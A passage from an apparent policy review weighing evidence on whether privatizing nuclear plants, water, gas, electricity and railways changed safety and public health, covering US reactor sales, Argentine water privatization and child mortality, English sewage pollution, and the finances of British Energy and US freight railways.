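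The gains were largest in May and November, the usual months for refuelling, and refuelling accounted for 73% of all the days reactors spent shut down. This suggests that quicker refuelling supplied much of the extra output. Quicker refuelling could be good or bad for safety, because specialist crews who move from plant to plant may do the same work faster, or a company may be saving days by inspecting less. Output would rise in either case, so the output figures can't show which happened.

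The consolidation of reactors under larger operators explains only part of the gain. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with 0.48 percentage points more output, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of a sale from 10.2 to 7.8 points. About a quarter of the improvement could therefore have come from consolidation, although the estimate for consolidation is imprecise. Among reactors that utilities never sold, the gain from each additional reactor was larger, at 0.87 points, and statistically significant. Utilities could have obtained that benefit by merging their nuclear operations, without changing how they earned money.

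*Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) replicated the increase in output with additional years of data and found that it held under different specifications. The result may not hold elsewhere, since *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found modest or no improvement from restructuring at nuclear plants outside the United States.

### What a day's outage costs the owner

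Hausman suggests that safety and output both improved because merchant generators lose so much profit when a plant shuts down. At Davis and Wolfram's prices of $60 per megawatt-hour for power and $7 for fuel, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.27 million for each day it is shut. The average outage lasts 21 days and costs about $27 million, and a year's outage costs over $460 million.

These sums give the owner a reason to prevent breakdowns. Suppose that a repair costs *C* and lowers the probability of an outage lasting *D* days by *p*. It pays for itself if

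*C < p × D × $1.27 million*

An owner that sells power at market prices should be willing to spend up to $1.27 million to reduce the risk of a 100-day shutdown by one percentage point. A price-regulated utility gains much less from the same reduction if its customers will pay for the replacement power. State regulators could refuse to let utilities charge customers for the cost of a badly run reactor, but according to Davis and Wolfram they rarely did, partly because it is hard to tell bad management from bad luck.

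By this formula, the owner gains less from repairing an emergency pump that sits idle in normal operation. A fault in the pump stops the plant only if somebody finds it and the rules then require a shutdown. If the probability of that is 10%, the repair is worth a tenth as much to the owner, about $127,000, although the pump may be essential in an accident. The incentive also depends on the price of electricity. At $30 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses only about $550,000 for each day the plant is shut, so maintenance that pays at $60 may not pay when power is cheap. It may also not pay when the plant is close to closing.

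Merchant owners' investments fit this account. Lei, Tsai and Kleit (2017), in *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity*, found that owners of deregulated reactors were more likely to invest in uprates, which allow a reactor to run above its original power limit. Yozwiak found the reverse at coal, oil and gas plants, which were 9.1% smaller on average after a sale than they would have been under price regulation. The reduction was 3.5% at plants that probably ran most of the time and 13.5% at those that probably ran intermittently. The new owners seem to have invested where extra capacity would earn the most, which gives no assurance that they would also invest in equipment that earns nothing.

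Regulators can create the same incentive without a sale. From 1988, California paid Pacific Gas and Electric a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour from its Diablo Canyon plant, and output rose substantially under the same owner. By the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states had some kind of incentive scheme, though the results were mixed. Some of the unsold reactors therefore also had a financial reason to avoid outages, so the comparison may understate the effect of moving from pure cost-based pricing to the market.

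### Did the sold reactors become safer?

Hausman used difference-in-differences to test safety directly. She compared sold with unsold reactors, adjusted for national trends and for differences in technology and size, and examined four outcomes:

- initiating events, which she describes as unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction;
- fires;
- escalated enforcement, the NRC's formal action against more serious violations;
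- the radiation dose that workers received.

All four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare, but says they hold up under several specifications. The extra 13 or 14 days of operation would by themselves add about 4% to the yearly number of events, so a fall in that number slightly understates the improvement per day of operation.

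The four outcomes are not fully independent, since the same fault can cause a shutdown and bring a penalty. Lower radiation doses could reflect less inspection and repair rather than better safety, because workers receive much of their dose while servicing a reactor that is shut down. Enforcement also depends on what inspectors look for.

Automatic shutdowns, or "scrams", are harder to miss. A safety system rapidly inserts control rods to stop the nuclear reaction, usually because equipment has failed or an operator has made a mistake. Davis and Wolfram counted 831 scrams between 1999 and 2009, or 0.73 per reactor-year. They estimate that a sale reduced scrams by about 30%, or roughly ten a year across all 48 reactors. The reduction is not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.09), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 5%. Before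 adjustment for differences between reactors, however, scrams per hour of operation fell steadily in both groups, with little sign of a faster fall at the sold reactors.

Lei and Tsai disputed the data and methods behind Hausman's result for initiating events. Their own estimate was smaller than Hausman's, and it was no longer statistically significant under any of their main variations when they used only data from before 2008 or left out just 2008 and 2009. Hausman's two-page reply, *Comment* (2019), appeared in the same journal issue.

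The result might depend on those two years for either of two reasons. New owners may have needed several years to change how their plants worked, in which case the benefit would be clearest towards the end. Or the sold reactors may just have been lucky in those years. At the average rate, 48 reactors would have about 70 scrams in two years, and chance alone could easily move that total by 15 in either direction. Data from after 2009 would help to decide between these explanations, because a real and growing benefit should be clearer in later years.

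Even a small, statistically insignificant reduction is evidence against the prediction that merchant owners would let their reactors break down more often. Davis and Wolfram's limit of about 5% makes a large increase in scrams unlikely. The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is much weaker. For initiating events, it depends on choices of data and method that competent researchers dispute, and Lei and Tsai's criticism does not settle whether fires, enforcement or radiation doses improved. The finding that output rose has been replicated.

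### The bad years before the sales

This kind of comparison can mislead if the sold plants were performing unusually badly just before their sale. Ten reactors stood idle for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them, compared with about five expected if the outages and sales were unrelated. These outages lower the sold group's average performance before the sale, so an ordinary recovery afterwards can look like a benefit of the sale.

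Suppose, in the invented example used earlier, that the sold reactors would normally have had 1.1 shutdowns a year, and a few bad years had raised the figure to 1.5. Their real improvement would then be 0.4, the same as at the unsold reactors, and the estimated effect of the sales would shrink from −0.4 to zero.

Davis and Wolfram could check how much the bad years contributed to the gain in output. The gain fell from 10.2 percentage points to 8.2 when they left out the ten reactors, and to 7.4 when they instead allowed for each long outage and the three years after it. Recovery may therefore account for roughly a quarter of the increase. They prefer the 10.2 figure because a merchant generator has a very strong incentive to avoid a year without income, so they count preventing long outages as part of the benefit of a sale.

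This is a fair argument about later outages, but it overstates how much the sales did to end the earlier ones. Under a new oversight programme, NRC inspectors had found dozens of problems at several plants, which led to the long shutdowns. If the owners repaired their plants because the regulator insisted, they would have done so without a sale. The same problem affects Hausman's enforcement measure, because a campaign against weak plants would produce many penalties in the late 1990s and fewer once the owners had fixed the faults.

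The timing also suggests that some of the recovery came before the sales. Output at the reactors that utilities would later sell began to climb steeply in the late 1990s, but only three of the 48 were sold before 2000. Utilities may have been repairing neglected plants or preparing them for buyers. Improvement before a sale raises the "before" average and makes the sale look less beneficial, while a run of bad years before a sale has the opposite effect. Nobody has shown that the two distortions cancel out, least of all for safety.

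Deregulation itself may have caused the bad years before the sales. Utilities knew by the mid-1990s that competition was coming, and some cut costs to prepare for it, as Northeast Utilities did at its Millstone plant in Connecticut. Any resulting neglect would be a harm of the reform, but a comparison based on sale dates would attribute it to the old system and treat the recovery as a benefit of the new one.

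Davis and Wolfram could track employment around the time of the sales at only six sold plants. It fell by 18% from the late 1990s to 2002, compared with about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few for firm conclusions, and the figures do not separate the seller's cuts from the buyer's. Still, the new owners' plants produced more electricity with fewer people. Scrams did not rise noticeably, but the effects of losing experienced staff might take longer to appear.

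### From minor events to serious accidents

These measures do not include the most important risk, a catastrophic release of radiation. Hausman says that nobody can measure this risk directly and that she presumes her outcomes rise and fall with it. The absence of core damage at the sold reactors adds little because, by the 3/*N* rule, a clean record of this length is only weak evidence of safety.

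Whether fewer scrams mean fewer disasters depends on the rest of the plant. In simplified form, the yearly risk of core damage from one kind of upset is

*r = f × q*

where *f* is how often the upset happens and *q* is the probability that the safety systems then fail to cool the reactor. A 30% reduction in *f* lowers the risk by 30% if *q* stays the same. But if *q* rises by 43%, the whole benefit disappears, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Counts of scrams measure *f* and contain almost no information about *q*.

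Merchant owners gain more from reducing *f* than *q*, because standby equipment earns nothing. They could therefore reduce *f*, which researchers can count, while neglecting *q*, which researchers cannot observe. Nothing in these studies indicates that this happened. Enforcement records provide some evidence on this, since inspectors check standby equipment, and serious enforcement actions declined on Hausman's figures.

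The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows that a successful shutdown doesn't guarantee safety. The reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid. The tsunami then destroyed the emergency diesel generators. Without electricity to run the cooling systems, three reactor cores melted.

The American reforms seem to have increased the risk to reactors from grid faults. In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai studied faults between 1990 and 2011 that either forced one of 104 American reactors to shut down or cut off its outside power. Using a Cox regression, which estimates how conditions affect the likelihood that the next event will occur at any given moment, he found that such faults became significantly more likely once a region had an organized wholesale market and an independent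 grid operator.

Tsai traced the increase to how operators ran the grid, which now carried far more electricity over longer distances than its designers had planned for, so the plants' new owners were probably not to blame. The extra risk was concentrated in the summer, when demand peaks. Equipment failures and human error on the grid did not explain the increase, so he found no support for the fear that companies were neglecting their power lines.

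Tsai's result concerns the market as a whole, while Hausman's and Davis and Wolfram's results concern the sale of individual reactors. Most sold reactors, however, were in regions with such markets. If grid faults caused extra shutdowns there, the owners may have reduced malfunctions inside their plants by more than the totals suggest. People living near a reactor face the risk from both plant malfunctions and grid faults. A reform can improve how each plant is run and still weaken the power supply that all of them need in an emergency.

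### Safety ratings and restarts up to 2026

The NRC's annual ratings do not show a gap between sold and unsold reactors. The five reactors rated below the top category for 2025 each had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve (NRC, 2026).

| Reactor in the second category for 2025 | State | Sold to a merchant generator in 1999–2007? |
|---|---|---|
| Hope Creek | New Jersey | Yes |
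| South Texas Project 2 | Texas | Yes |
| V.C. Summer | South Carolina | No |
| Watts Bar 1 | Tennessee | No |
| Watts Bar 2 | Tennessee | No |

About 40 of the 95 rated reactors are among the 48 that utilities sold, so about 5% of each group is in the second category. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, owns both Watts Bar reactors. Only five reactors are below the top category, so changing one rating would be enough to make either group look better.

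The ratings are not fully comparable from year to year, either. For 2024, nine of 94 reactors were in the second category, according to the NRC (2025). The ratings appeared to improve in 2025, but a federal government shutdown prevented the NRC from completing some planned inspections that year. In 2026 the agency also changed how it screens inspection findings. Its staff can now let a company choose between contesting a preliminary finding and going straight to a final one, according to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Future ratings may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the plants.

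Restarted plants will add a few cases of a different kind to this comparison. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) reports that companies are bringing three closed American plants back into service. Utilities sold all three (Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the former Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania) between 1999 and 2007.

Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. In October the NRC agreed to let Holtec retrieve it. The restart continued despite safety findings about the work environment (Combs, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, 2026). By 30 November Holtec had finished loading the fuel and closed the reactor vessel, and the plant was in cold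 shutdown, the stage before operators start heating it (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026).

Palisades was also among the 90 reactors with the top rating for 2025, though it produced no electricity that year. Once it is running, its record will be hard to use as evidence about merchant ownership, because any faults could come from the years it spent out of service awaiting dismantling, from the restart work or from how Holtec runs it.

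## Measuring harm to the public from water, gas and electricity utilities

Much of the harm that water, gas and electricity companies do to the public is less visible than a derailment or a meltdown. A child who drinks contaminated water may die of diarrhoea at home without any investigator tracing the death to a particular pipe. Sewage can enter a river that farms also pollute. To judge whether a new owner made a utility safer, researchers have to work out how much of the illness or pollution the utility caused.

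Utilities also harm people by failing to reach them, whereas trains pose no danger to people who live far from the railway. A household without piped water may drink from an unprotected well or have too little water to wash properly, and both spread disease. Extending a water network can therefore improve public health even if existing customers notice no difference.

### Child deaths after Argentina privatized its water

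*Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared child deaths in Argentine municipalities that did and did not privatize their water services. During the 1990s, these services passed from public to private companies in 138 of the country's 494 municipalities, which had almost 60% of the population. Public companies or non-profit cooperatives ran the water services in nearly all the others.

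Galiani and colleagues estimate that privatization reduced deaths of children under five by about 8%, and by 26% in the poorest areas. In a 2002 draft, they estimated an overall reduction of 5 to 7% and calculated that privatization prevented about 375 child deaths a year.

Galiani and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method of the reactor studies, on 165,542 child deaths from 1990 to 1999. Their death rate is the number of children under five who died in a year, divided by the number alive at the start of that year. It averaged 6.25 per 1,000 in 1990. In a 2004 draft with the same headline results, they give several reasons to think that the municipalities that privatized were comparable to those that did not. Death rates in the two groups fell in parallel until 1995, when few places had yet privatized, and a formal test found no significant difference between the earlier trends.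 Larger and poorer municipalities were more likely to privatize, and those under the opposition Radical party were less likely, but neither the level of child mortality nor recent changes in it predicted the decision. The American reactors had a run of bad years before their sales, but there is no sign of a similar pattern in these municipalities.

The estimated effect is 5.3% with all municipalities included and 8.6% without those that had no similar municipality in the other group. It rises to 10% when the closest matches get more weight.

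The effect also varied with poverty. Deaths did not fall measurably where less than a quarter of households lived in poverty, defined by conditions such as overcrowding or having no toilet. They fell by 14% where the share was between a quarter and a half, and by 26.5% where it was more than half. Better-off families mostly had piped water already, or could afford a pumped well, a septic tank or bottled water.

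### Checking the cause of death

Hospitals or other services might have improved in the same municipalities at the same time. Galiani and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for different causes of death. If water was responsible, deaths from infection should have fallen, but not deaths from accidents or cancer.

| Cause of death, children under five | Deaths per 1,000 in 1990 | Estimated effect of privatization (standard error) | Change |
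|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious and parasitic diseases, after the first 28 days | 0.565 | −0.103 (0.048) | −18% |
| Any cause in the first 28 days | 2.316 | −0.266 (0.105) | −11% |
| All other causes | 2.565 | −0.082 (0.114) | −3%, not significant |

The results follow the expected pattern, but Galiani and colleagues seem to go too far in believing that this rules out almost any other plausible explanation. More than half of the estimated reduction is in deaths in the first 28 days of life, which Argentine statistics put into one category whatever the cause. Some of these deaths were from infections that clean water might have prevented, but better maternity care would also have saved newborns.

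The result for other causes is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.114, so it is compatible with a fall of up to about 12%, which is proportionally as large as the fall among newborns. The check found no effect where there should be none, but it could have missed a fairly large one.

Neighbouring municipalities also share epidemics and provincial health programmes, so their results are not fully independent. When Galiani and colleagues allowed for this, the fall in infectious disease was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the reductions among newborns and in the poorest municipalities still were. Privatization therefore probably saved children's lives in poor areas, but the national figure of 8% is much less certain.

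### Wider coverage or cleaner water?

Privatization could have saved lives by connecting more homes or by improving the water that existing customers received. Between 1991 and 1997, the share of households outside the capital with piped water rose from 64.0% to 71.4% in municipalities that had privatized by 1996, and from 86.6% to 89.8% in those that had not. Galiani and colleagues attribute the difference between these increases, 4.2 percentage points, to privatization.

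A rough calculation suggests that these new connections cannot explain the whole effect. If only children in newly connected homes benefited, then

*fall in the overall death rate = extra share of homes connected × fall in the death rate in those homes*

The estimated overall fall was about 0.54 deaths per 1,000 children. If all of it came from the 4.2% of homes that were newly connected, deaths in those homes would have had to fall by about 13 per 1,000. But even in the poorest municipalities, only about 9 children in 1,000 died each year before privatization. At that rate, preventing every child death in the newly connected homes would not account for the estimated fall.

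Coverage may have grown more than these figures show, because the 1997 survey included none of the poorest municipalities. New connections may also have protected neighbouring households, since many of these diseases are contagious. If neither is true, either existing customers got better water or the estimated effect on deaths is too high.

Service quality improved in Greater Buenos Aires, the only area for which Galiani and colleagues had detailed figures. The water became about 70% less cloudy, the average wait for a repair fell from 180 days to 32, and summer shortages ended. The private company also made about 584,000 new connections between 1993 and 2000, 85% of them for low-income or lower-middle-income households. Galiani and colleagues think wider access was probably one of the most important reasons for the fall in deaths, but they did not estimate how much of the fall came from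 access and how much from quality.

### Private water operators in African cities

In *The child health implications of privatizing Africa's urban water supply*, Kosec (2014) studied 39 African countries from 1986 to 2010 and found that private participation in water supply reduced diarrhoea among urban children under five by 2.6 percentage points, or 16% of its average level. The poorest households benefited most. Private participation included leases and management contracts, so this is evidence about private operation more than private ownership.

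Governments may bring in private operators because the public service is failing, which could make private operation look worse than it is. To avoid this bias, Kosec's 2013 working paper used colonial history as a cause of privatization unrelated to children's health. A French water company is more likely to win a contract in a former French colony, especially while French companies are expanding elsewhere. Kosec calculated that when a former colonizer gained another 10% of the private water market outside Africa, the probability of private participation in its former colony rose by 4.4 percentage points. She then used only these shifts to estimate how private participation affected children's health.

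In the working paper, the estimated reduction in diarrhoea was 5.6 percentage points by this method and 2.2 to 2.6 points by a simpler comparison. The published figure is 2.6 points, the top of the range from the simpler comparison, so the larger estimate should be treated with caution.

Kosec made two checks similar to the Argentine one. Private operation of urban water had no effect on coughs and other signs of respiratory illness in the same children, or on diarrhoea among rural children, whom the contracts did not cover. This makes a general improvement in health care an unlikely explanation. However, her method relies on variation from only six former colonizers, and if one of them also gave more aid for urban sanitation while its water companies were growing, both checks could miss it.

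Kosec also found that private participation raised the use of piped water by 9.7 percentage points, which she suggests may be a reason for the better health. As in Argentina, the new users are too few to explain the whole improvement. To do so, their risk of diarrhoea in any two weeks would have had to fall by about 27 percentage points, but the average risk was about 16%. She also links private participation to a 7.8-point rise in school attendance. Children who spend less time fetching water may go to school more often, but a rise this large might also mean that other things were improving at the same time.

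Piped water does not always improve health. Kosec cites research showing that better access reduced infant deaths in Brazil, but that a Moroccan programme that helped families replace a free communal tap with their own did not reduce diarrhoea. In the Philippines, access to cleaner piped water was associated with worse sanitation in the community, apparently because people took fewer precautions.

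### Drinking water and sewage in England and Wales

The 1989 sale covered all ten regional water authorities in England and Wales, so none remained public for comparison. Until then the authorities had both treated sewage and policed river pollution, which makes their pollution records a poor baseline.

Drinking water and sewage should be assessed separately. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, a group of members of Parliament, said in *Reforming the water sector* (2026) that drinking water is one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well. It was much more critical of sewage overflows, pollution incidents and interruptions to supply.

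Drinking water is easier to judge because inspectors can test a sample from a tap against a legal limit, and the company controls most of what happens to the water before it reaches the tap. But good results today do not show that privatization improved the water, because stricter standards and a specialist inspectorate could have achieved the same under public ownership.

Sewage pollution varies widely between water companies. The Environment Agency, which regulates river pollution in England, gave only one company its top rating of four stars for 2025, according to *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026), a statement from Defra, the environment ministry. Southern Water, Thames Water, South West Water and Yorkshire Water each got one star. There were also six incidents in Category 1, the most serious category. All the English companies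 are private and answer to the same regulators, so private ownership alone cannot explain why some perform much better than others.

The condition of rivers is a poor measure of water companies' conduct, because a company could stop all its spills and the river could still be in poor condition. Marsh (2026) reports in *Just 14% of England’s surface waters achieve good ecological status* that only 14.3% of England's rivers, lakes and estuaries are in good ecological condition. But farms are another major source of pollution. They caused 53 serious incidents in 2025, down from 74 the year before, according to Case (2026) in *Serious farm pollution down 28%, but slurry risks persist*.

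Counting incidents at the companies' own sites avoids this problem, but the count depends on who reports them. The Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) lists both self-reporting and the number of incidents among the measures the agency uses to rate companies. A company that looks harder for its own leaks will do better on self-reporting but may look worse on the number of incidents. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wants regulators to do more to verify the data that companies supply. It adds in *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* that frequent minor pollution can go unpunished even when its combined effect is large.

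The long-term trend in sewage spills is unknown. England's storm overflows release untreated sewage when the sewers are too full, and companies did not finish fitting monitors to them until the end of 2023, so nobody can compare the spills recorded now with those of the 1980s.

Welsh Water has had no shareholders since 2001, which makes it similar to Network Rail before 2014. It had nine serious pollution incidents in 2025, one of the worst records in England and Wales (Shipton, 2026, *Welsh Water criticised for high incidence of serious pollution incidents*). The other Welsh company, Hafren Dyfrdwy, belongs to the shareholder-owned Severn Trent group and continued to perform strongly (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Data shows mixed picture for water company environmental performance*), but it is far smaller than Welsh Water and has fewer sewers that could fail. The comparison is too crude to show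 that shareholder ownership is better, but it is evidence that removing shareholders does not by itself prevent pollution.

Scottish Water has always been publicly owned, but it is hard to compare with the English companies. Scotland has far fewer people per square kilometre, so its rivers would probably be cleaner under any owner. For years Scottish Water also monitored a much smaller share of its overflows, so a low count of recorded spills could reflect a lack of monitors.

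The Independent Water Commission, a government-appointed review led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, did not settle the question of ownership either. Ministers had ruled out nationalization before the review began. Its final report, published in July 2025, focused on regulation and recommended a single new water regulator, which the government now plans to create. The four existing regulators have begun to pool their data, starting with the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Water industry performance insights* (2026), a joint report on 17 companies.

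### Gas explosions, electric shocks and power cuts

Gas and electricity can kill more directly than water, but there is less research on how privatization affected their safety. The consultancy National Economic Research Associates produced the main British study in 1996. According to the OECD report, the study compared how often gas explosions occurred before and after privatization, and examined electrical injuries to workers and the public. For water, it covered only employee safety.

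The study is one of the 11 in the review *Profits before people*, whose reviewers wrote that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void". The review covered only OECD countries, so it left out the Argentine water study, which is probably the strongest evidence on utilities and public health.

Comparing the number of explosions before and after privatization does not account for any earlier trend. Some explosions also start with pipes or appliances inside the home, which the network's owner does not maintain.

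The 1996 study also came too early to show how the break-up of the gas industry affected safety. The government had sold British Gas as a single company in 1986. In 1995 ministers were still planning how to keep the network safe once several companies ran parts of it, as a debate recorded in the UK Parliament's *gas safety* shows. They intended to appoint a network manager who could override the other companies in an emergency. The manager would also have to write a safety case, a document explaining how it would control dangers across the whole network, and get the safety regulator to accept it. The government was trying to prevent the kind of unclear responsibilities that later contributed to the Hatfield rail crash.

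In *The Impact of Electricity Sector Privatization on Public Health*, Gonzalez-Eiras and Rossi (2007) looked for health benefits in Argentina, where 17 electricity companies serving 70% of the population were privatized between 1992 and 1998. They expected that more homes would get refrigerators and that power cuts would spoil less of the food inside, which would improve the diet of pregnant women and reduce food poisoning.

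The service did improve. Access to electricity rose by 2.3 percentage points more in provinces that privatized than in those that didn't. In Greater Buenos Aires, the hours of supply lost each year fell from 21 in 1988 to 5 in 2000–01. People in provinces with private electricity companies were also slightly more likely to own a refrigerator.

The evidence that health improved is much weaker. In their main estimates, Gonzalez-Eiras and Rossi found that privatization reduced the share of babies born weighing under 1,500 grams by 20 to 24%. The reduction was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the similarity of a province's figures from one year to the next. When they left out 12 cases in which a province had weighed fewer than 70% of its newborns in a year, the reduction shrank to 1.3%, so most of the apparent benefit depended on a few sets of incomplete records. The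 results for deaths from food poisoning were also too uncertain to support a conclusion, and Gonzalez-Eiras and Rossi advise against basing policy on any of these health effects.

### Why the results differ

The effect of privatization depends heavily on how bad the public service was. By 1990 the state company that supplied Buenos Aires was investing only a fifth of what it needed to maintain its supply. The private operator raised investment from about $25 million a year to about $200 million, while cutting the workforce from 7,365 to 3,800 in its first year. A new owner could hardly have achieved a similar gain in England, where almost every home already had safe piped water. The Argentine results support this explanation, since privatization had no measurable effect on child deaths in the better-off municipalities.

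The private owner's obligations also mattered. The Buenos Aires contract required the company to connect every household to the water network and 95% to the sewers within 35 years. But the poor benefited only after the terms changed. The regulator at first allowed a connection fee of nearly a month's earnings for a household at the poverty line. After protests, the company cut the fee to about a tenth of its original level and recovered the money through a fixed charge on all customers' bills. Argentina's private electricity companies had to pay penalties if power cuts exceeded a set limit, which gave them a direct reason to reduce interruptions.

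Such obligations work only if somebody can check that companies meet them. Galiani and colleagues argue that water suits private operation because a regulator can measure its quality and pressure and count new connections. At least for drinking water, this answers Hart and colleagues' worry about quality that no contract can specify. The argument applies less well to sewage in England, where for decades nobody measured most overflows. The people downstream are often not the company's customers, so neither their complaints nor their bills give it much reason to stop the spills.

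Both Argentine studies end before the worst of the country's economic crisis. In January 2002 the government converted utility charges from dollars to pesos at the old rate of one to one and banned companies from linking them to foreign inflation. Six months later a peso was worth about 25 US cents, and some utilities' charges had fallen by as much as 66% in dollar terms. The health gains of the 1990s came while private owners could still borrow abroad and expect a return on new pipes.

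## Checking whether the owner can pay for maintenance

A private water company that can no longer borrow or raise its charges has little to spend on pipes, and so does a state company whose government is short of money. Some of the owners in the earlier cases may have neglected their equipment for that reason. If so, maintenance should decline when an owner's income falls, and accidents should become more common some years later. Maintenance and safety should recover once the money returns, even under the same owner. If an owner could afford maintenance and still cut it, the cause must be something other than a lack of money.

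Private companies have an extra reason to neglect safety when they are close to failure. Savage points out that such a company can save on maintenance and training now and, if a major crash follows, use bankruptcy to escape the claims. Suppose that a repair costs *C* and lowers the probability of an accident by *p*. The accident would cost *L*, and the company is worth *V* to its shareholders. They can lose no more than *V*, so the repair pays for them only if

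*C < p × (the smaller of L and V)*

A repair that lowers the risk of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point is worth $10 million to a company that could pay the whole bill, but only $1 million to the shareholders of a company valued at $100 million.

The evidence from airlines is mixed. Savage cites research from 1990, based mainly on years before deregulation, which found that small and medium-sized American airlines with better finances also had better safety records. But apart from 1985, the early 1980s were the safest period for passengers in the history of aviation, even though price competition was straining airlines' finances.

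### American freight railways under the same owners

America's freight railways provide a better test, because most stayed private while their finances collapsed and recovered. Before 1980, federal rules made it hard for them to compete on price with trucks and barges or to close loss-making branch lines. Many went bankrupt, including Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry. From the mid-1960s the railways cut investment in track and equipment just as heavier freight cars came into use. Derailments from broken rails rose sharply. The death rate among railway employees, which had been falling for decades, also rose and did not resume its decline until 1973. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the railways were still earning too little to reinvest in their networks just before the Staggers Act of 1980.

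Safety improved greatly after the act restored the railways' finances, but money does not fully explain the timing. Savage compared yearly figures for accidents, track investment and federal inspections. Accidents caused by track defects began to fall after 1978, when inspections were already increasing, but track investment did not rise strongly until 1982. More money is a good explanation for the continued improvement in the 1980s, but not for its start.

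The railways also increasingly used unit trains, which carry one cargo to its destination without their cars being re-sorted in a yard. About 60% of derailments happen in yards and sidings, and the share of train-miles run in yards fell from 30% in the mid-1970s to about 11% in the early 2000s. If the risk per mile had stayed constant both in yards and elsewhere, this fall alone would have cut the derailment rate by a quarter to a half, depending on whether the 60% describes the start or the end of the period. The rate of collisions and derailments actually fell by about three-quarters.

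A study summarized by the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research institute, credits deregulation with the vast majority of the fall in accidents. The major freight railways had more than 11,000 accidents in 1978 and 1,867 in 2013, when they ran twice as many miles. Safety rules also helped, but mostly before 1980. The study counts the reduction in yard work as a benefit of deregulation, because the old rules had made unit trains largely impractical. So part of the gain came from the freedom to run trains differently, rather than from having more money to spend on track.

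In *The Determinants of Train Fatalities* (2005), Clarke and Loeb tested the effect of deregulation on train deaths, using data from 1976 to 1992. They used separate equations for deaths of trespassers, of people at level crossings, and of passengers and employees, and controlled for traffic, alcohol consumption and spending on safety. They estimated the equations together by seemingly unrelated regression, which allows for unexplained influences that the three kinds of death have in common.

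Deregulation was associated with fewer deaths in all three equations, and most of the results were statistically significant. According to the OECD report, Clarke and Loeb suspected that higher profits were the reason. They also found that spending on safety reduced deaths, which fits that explanation. But fewer than five of the 17 years they studied came before the Staggers Act, so their estimate could include the effect of anything else that changed at about that time. Track inspections were increasing, and the federal government was paying 90% of the cost of lights and gates at public level crossings. Most of the people killed are trespassers or people at crossings, and better track does little to protect them.

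Neither study can show how much of the improvement came from money. But the railways' record is good evidence that private ownership alone did not cause the neglect, because most of the companies recovered without changing owners.

### Owners that cut before the money ran out

Northeast Utilities, a price-regulated power company in New England, deliberately cut its nuclear spending. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, trace the policy to the mid-1980s, when management adopted a low-cost strategy then fashionable among consultants. The company kept to it for about a decade, despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public, and met many of its cost targets. The prospect of competition in the 1990s gave it another reason to continue. But frequent, long outages raised the risk that the NRC would close its reactors, and in 1996 the Millstone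 plant had to shut down.

In their book on the company, MacAvoy and Rosenthal ask whether managers took this risk because their pay depended on keeping costs down. Such pay could encourage neglect at a rich company as easily as at a poor one. Marty Bowling, the executive from another utility who led the recovery of Millstone's second reactor, blamed "ineffective leadership", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The two explanations overlap because the same leaders set the budgets.

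British Energy also made its most worrying cuts while it still seemed to be doing well. The British government privatized the company, which had eight nuclear power stations, in 1996. Its state-owned predecessors had already cut staff by 23% by 1994–95, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Making change effective*. British Energy then cut just over 1,000 more jobs by January 2000, a minister told Parliament (Hansard 2000).

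In 1999 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, audited British Energy to find out whether these cuts had gone too far, interviewing more than 250 people. The American campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000) later sent the audit to the NRC, because British Energy half-owned a company that was buying American reactors.

British Energy had planned the cuts assuming that private ownership would allow it to do less work, for example on plant modifications. The workload in England did not fall as expected, and in Scotland the company planned less work but had far more unplanned work than it expected. It filled the gaps with contractors, some of them its own former employees, and supervising them added to the remaining staff's workload. In several key areas the English business depended on a single expert. Some people worked a lot of overtime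 and did not report all of it. The inspectors also found that managers had approved some departures after the people had left.

The inspectors judged that staffing was too low in a few areas and told the company to stop cutting staff until it had dealt with their recommendations. They did not think the problems threatened the immediate safety of the reactors. Staff at all levels were committed to safe operation, and the company had delayed some profitable work to finish safety projects.

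A shortage of money cannot explain these cuts, because British Energy appeared to be prospering until early 2000, according to the National Audit Office's *Risk Management* (2004). A healthy balance sheet is therefore not enough to show that an owner is maintaining its plants or keeping the staff it needs.

### British Energy's rescue

From early 2000 the price of electricity collapsed, eventually to about 40% below its level in the previous market. The government had expected its market reforms to lower prices by at least 10 to 15%, which British Energy could have survived. The company had cut its operating cost per kilowatt-hour by about a third since 1994–95, but it still paid the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) about £400 million a year for fuel and reprocessing, and most of that cost was fixed. British Energy nevertheless paid dividends until July 2002, because it feared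 that stopping them would make its share price collapse.

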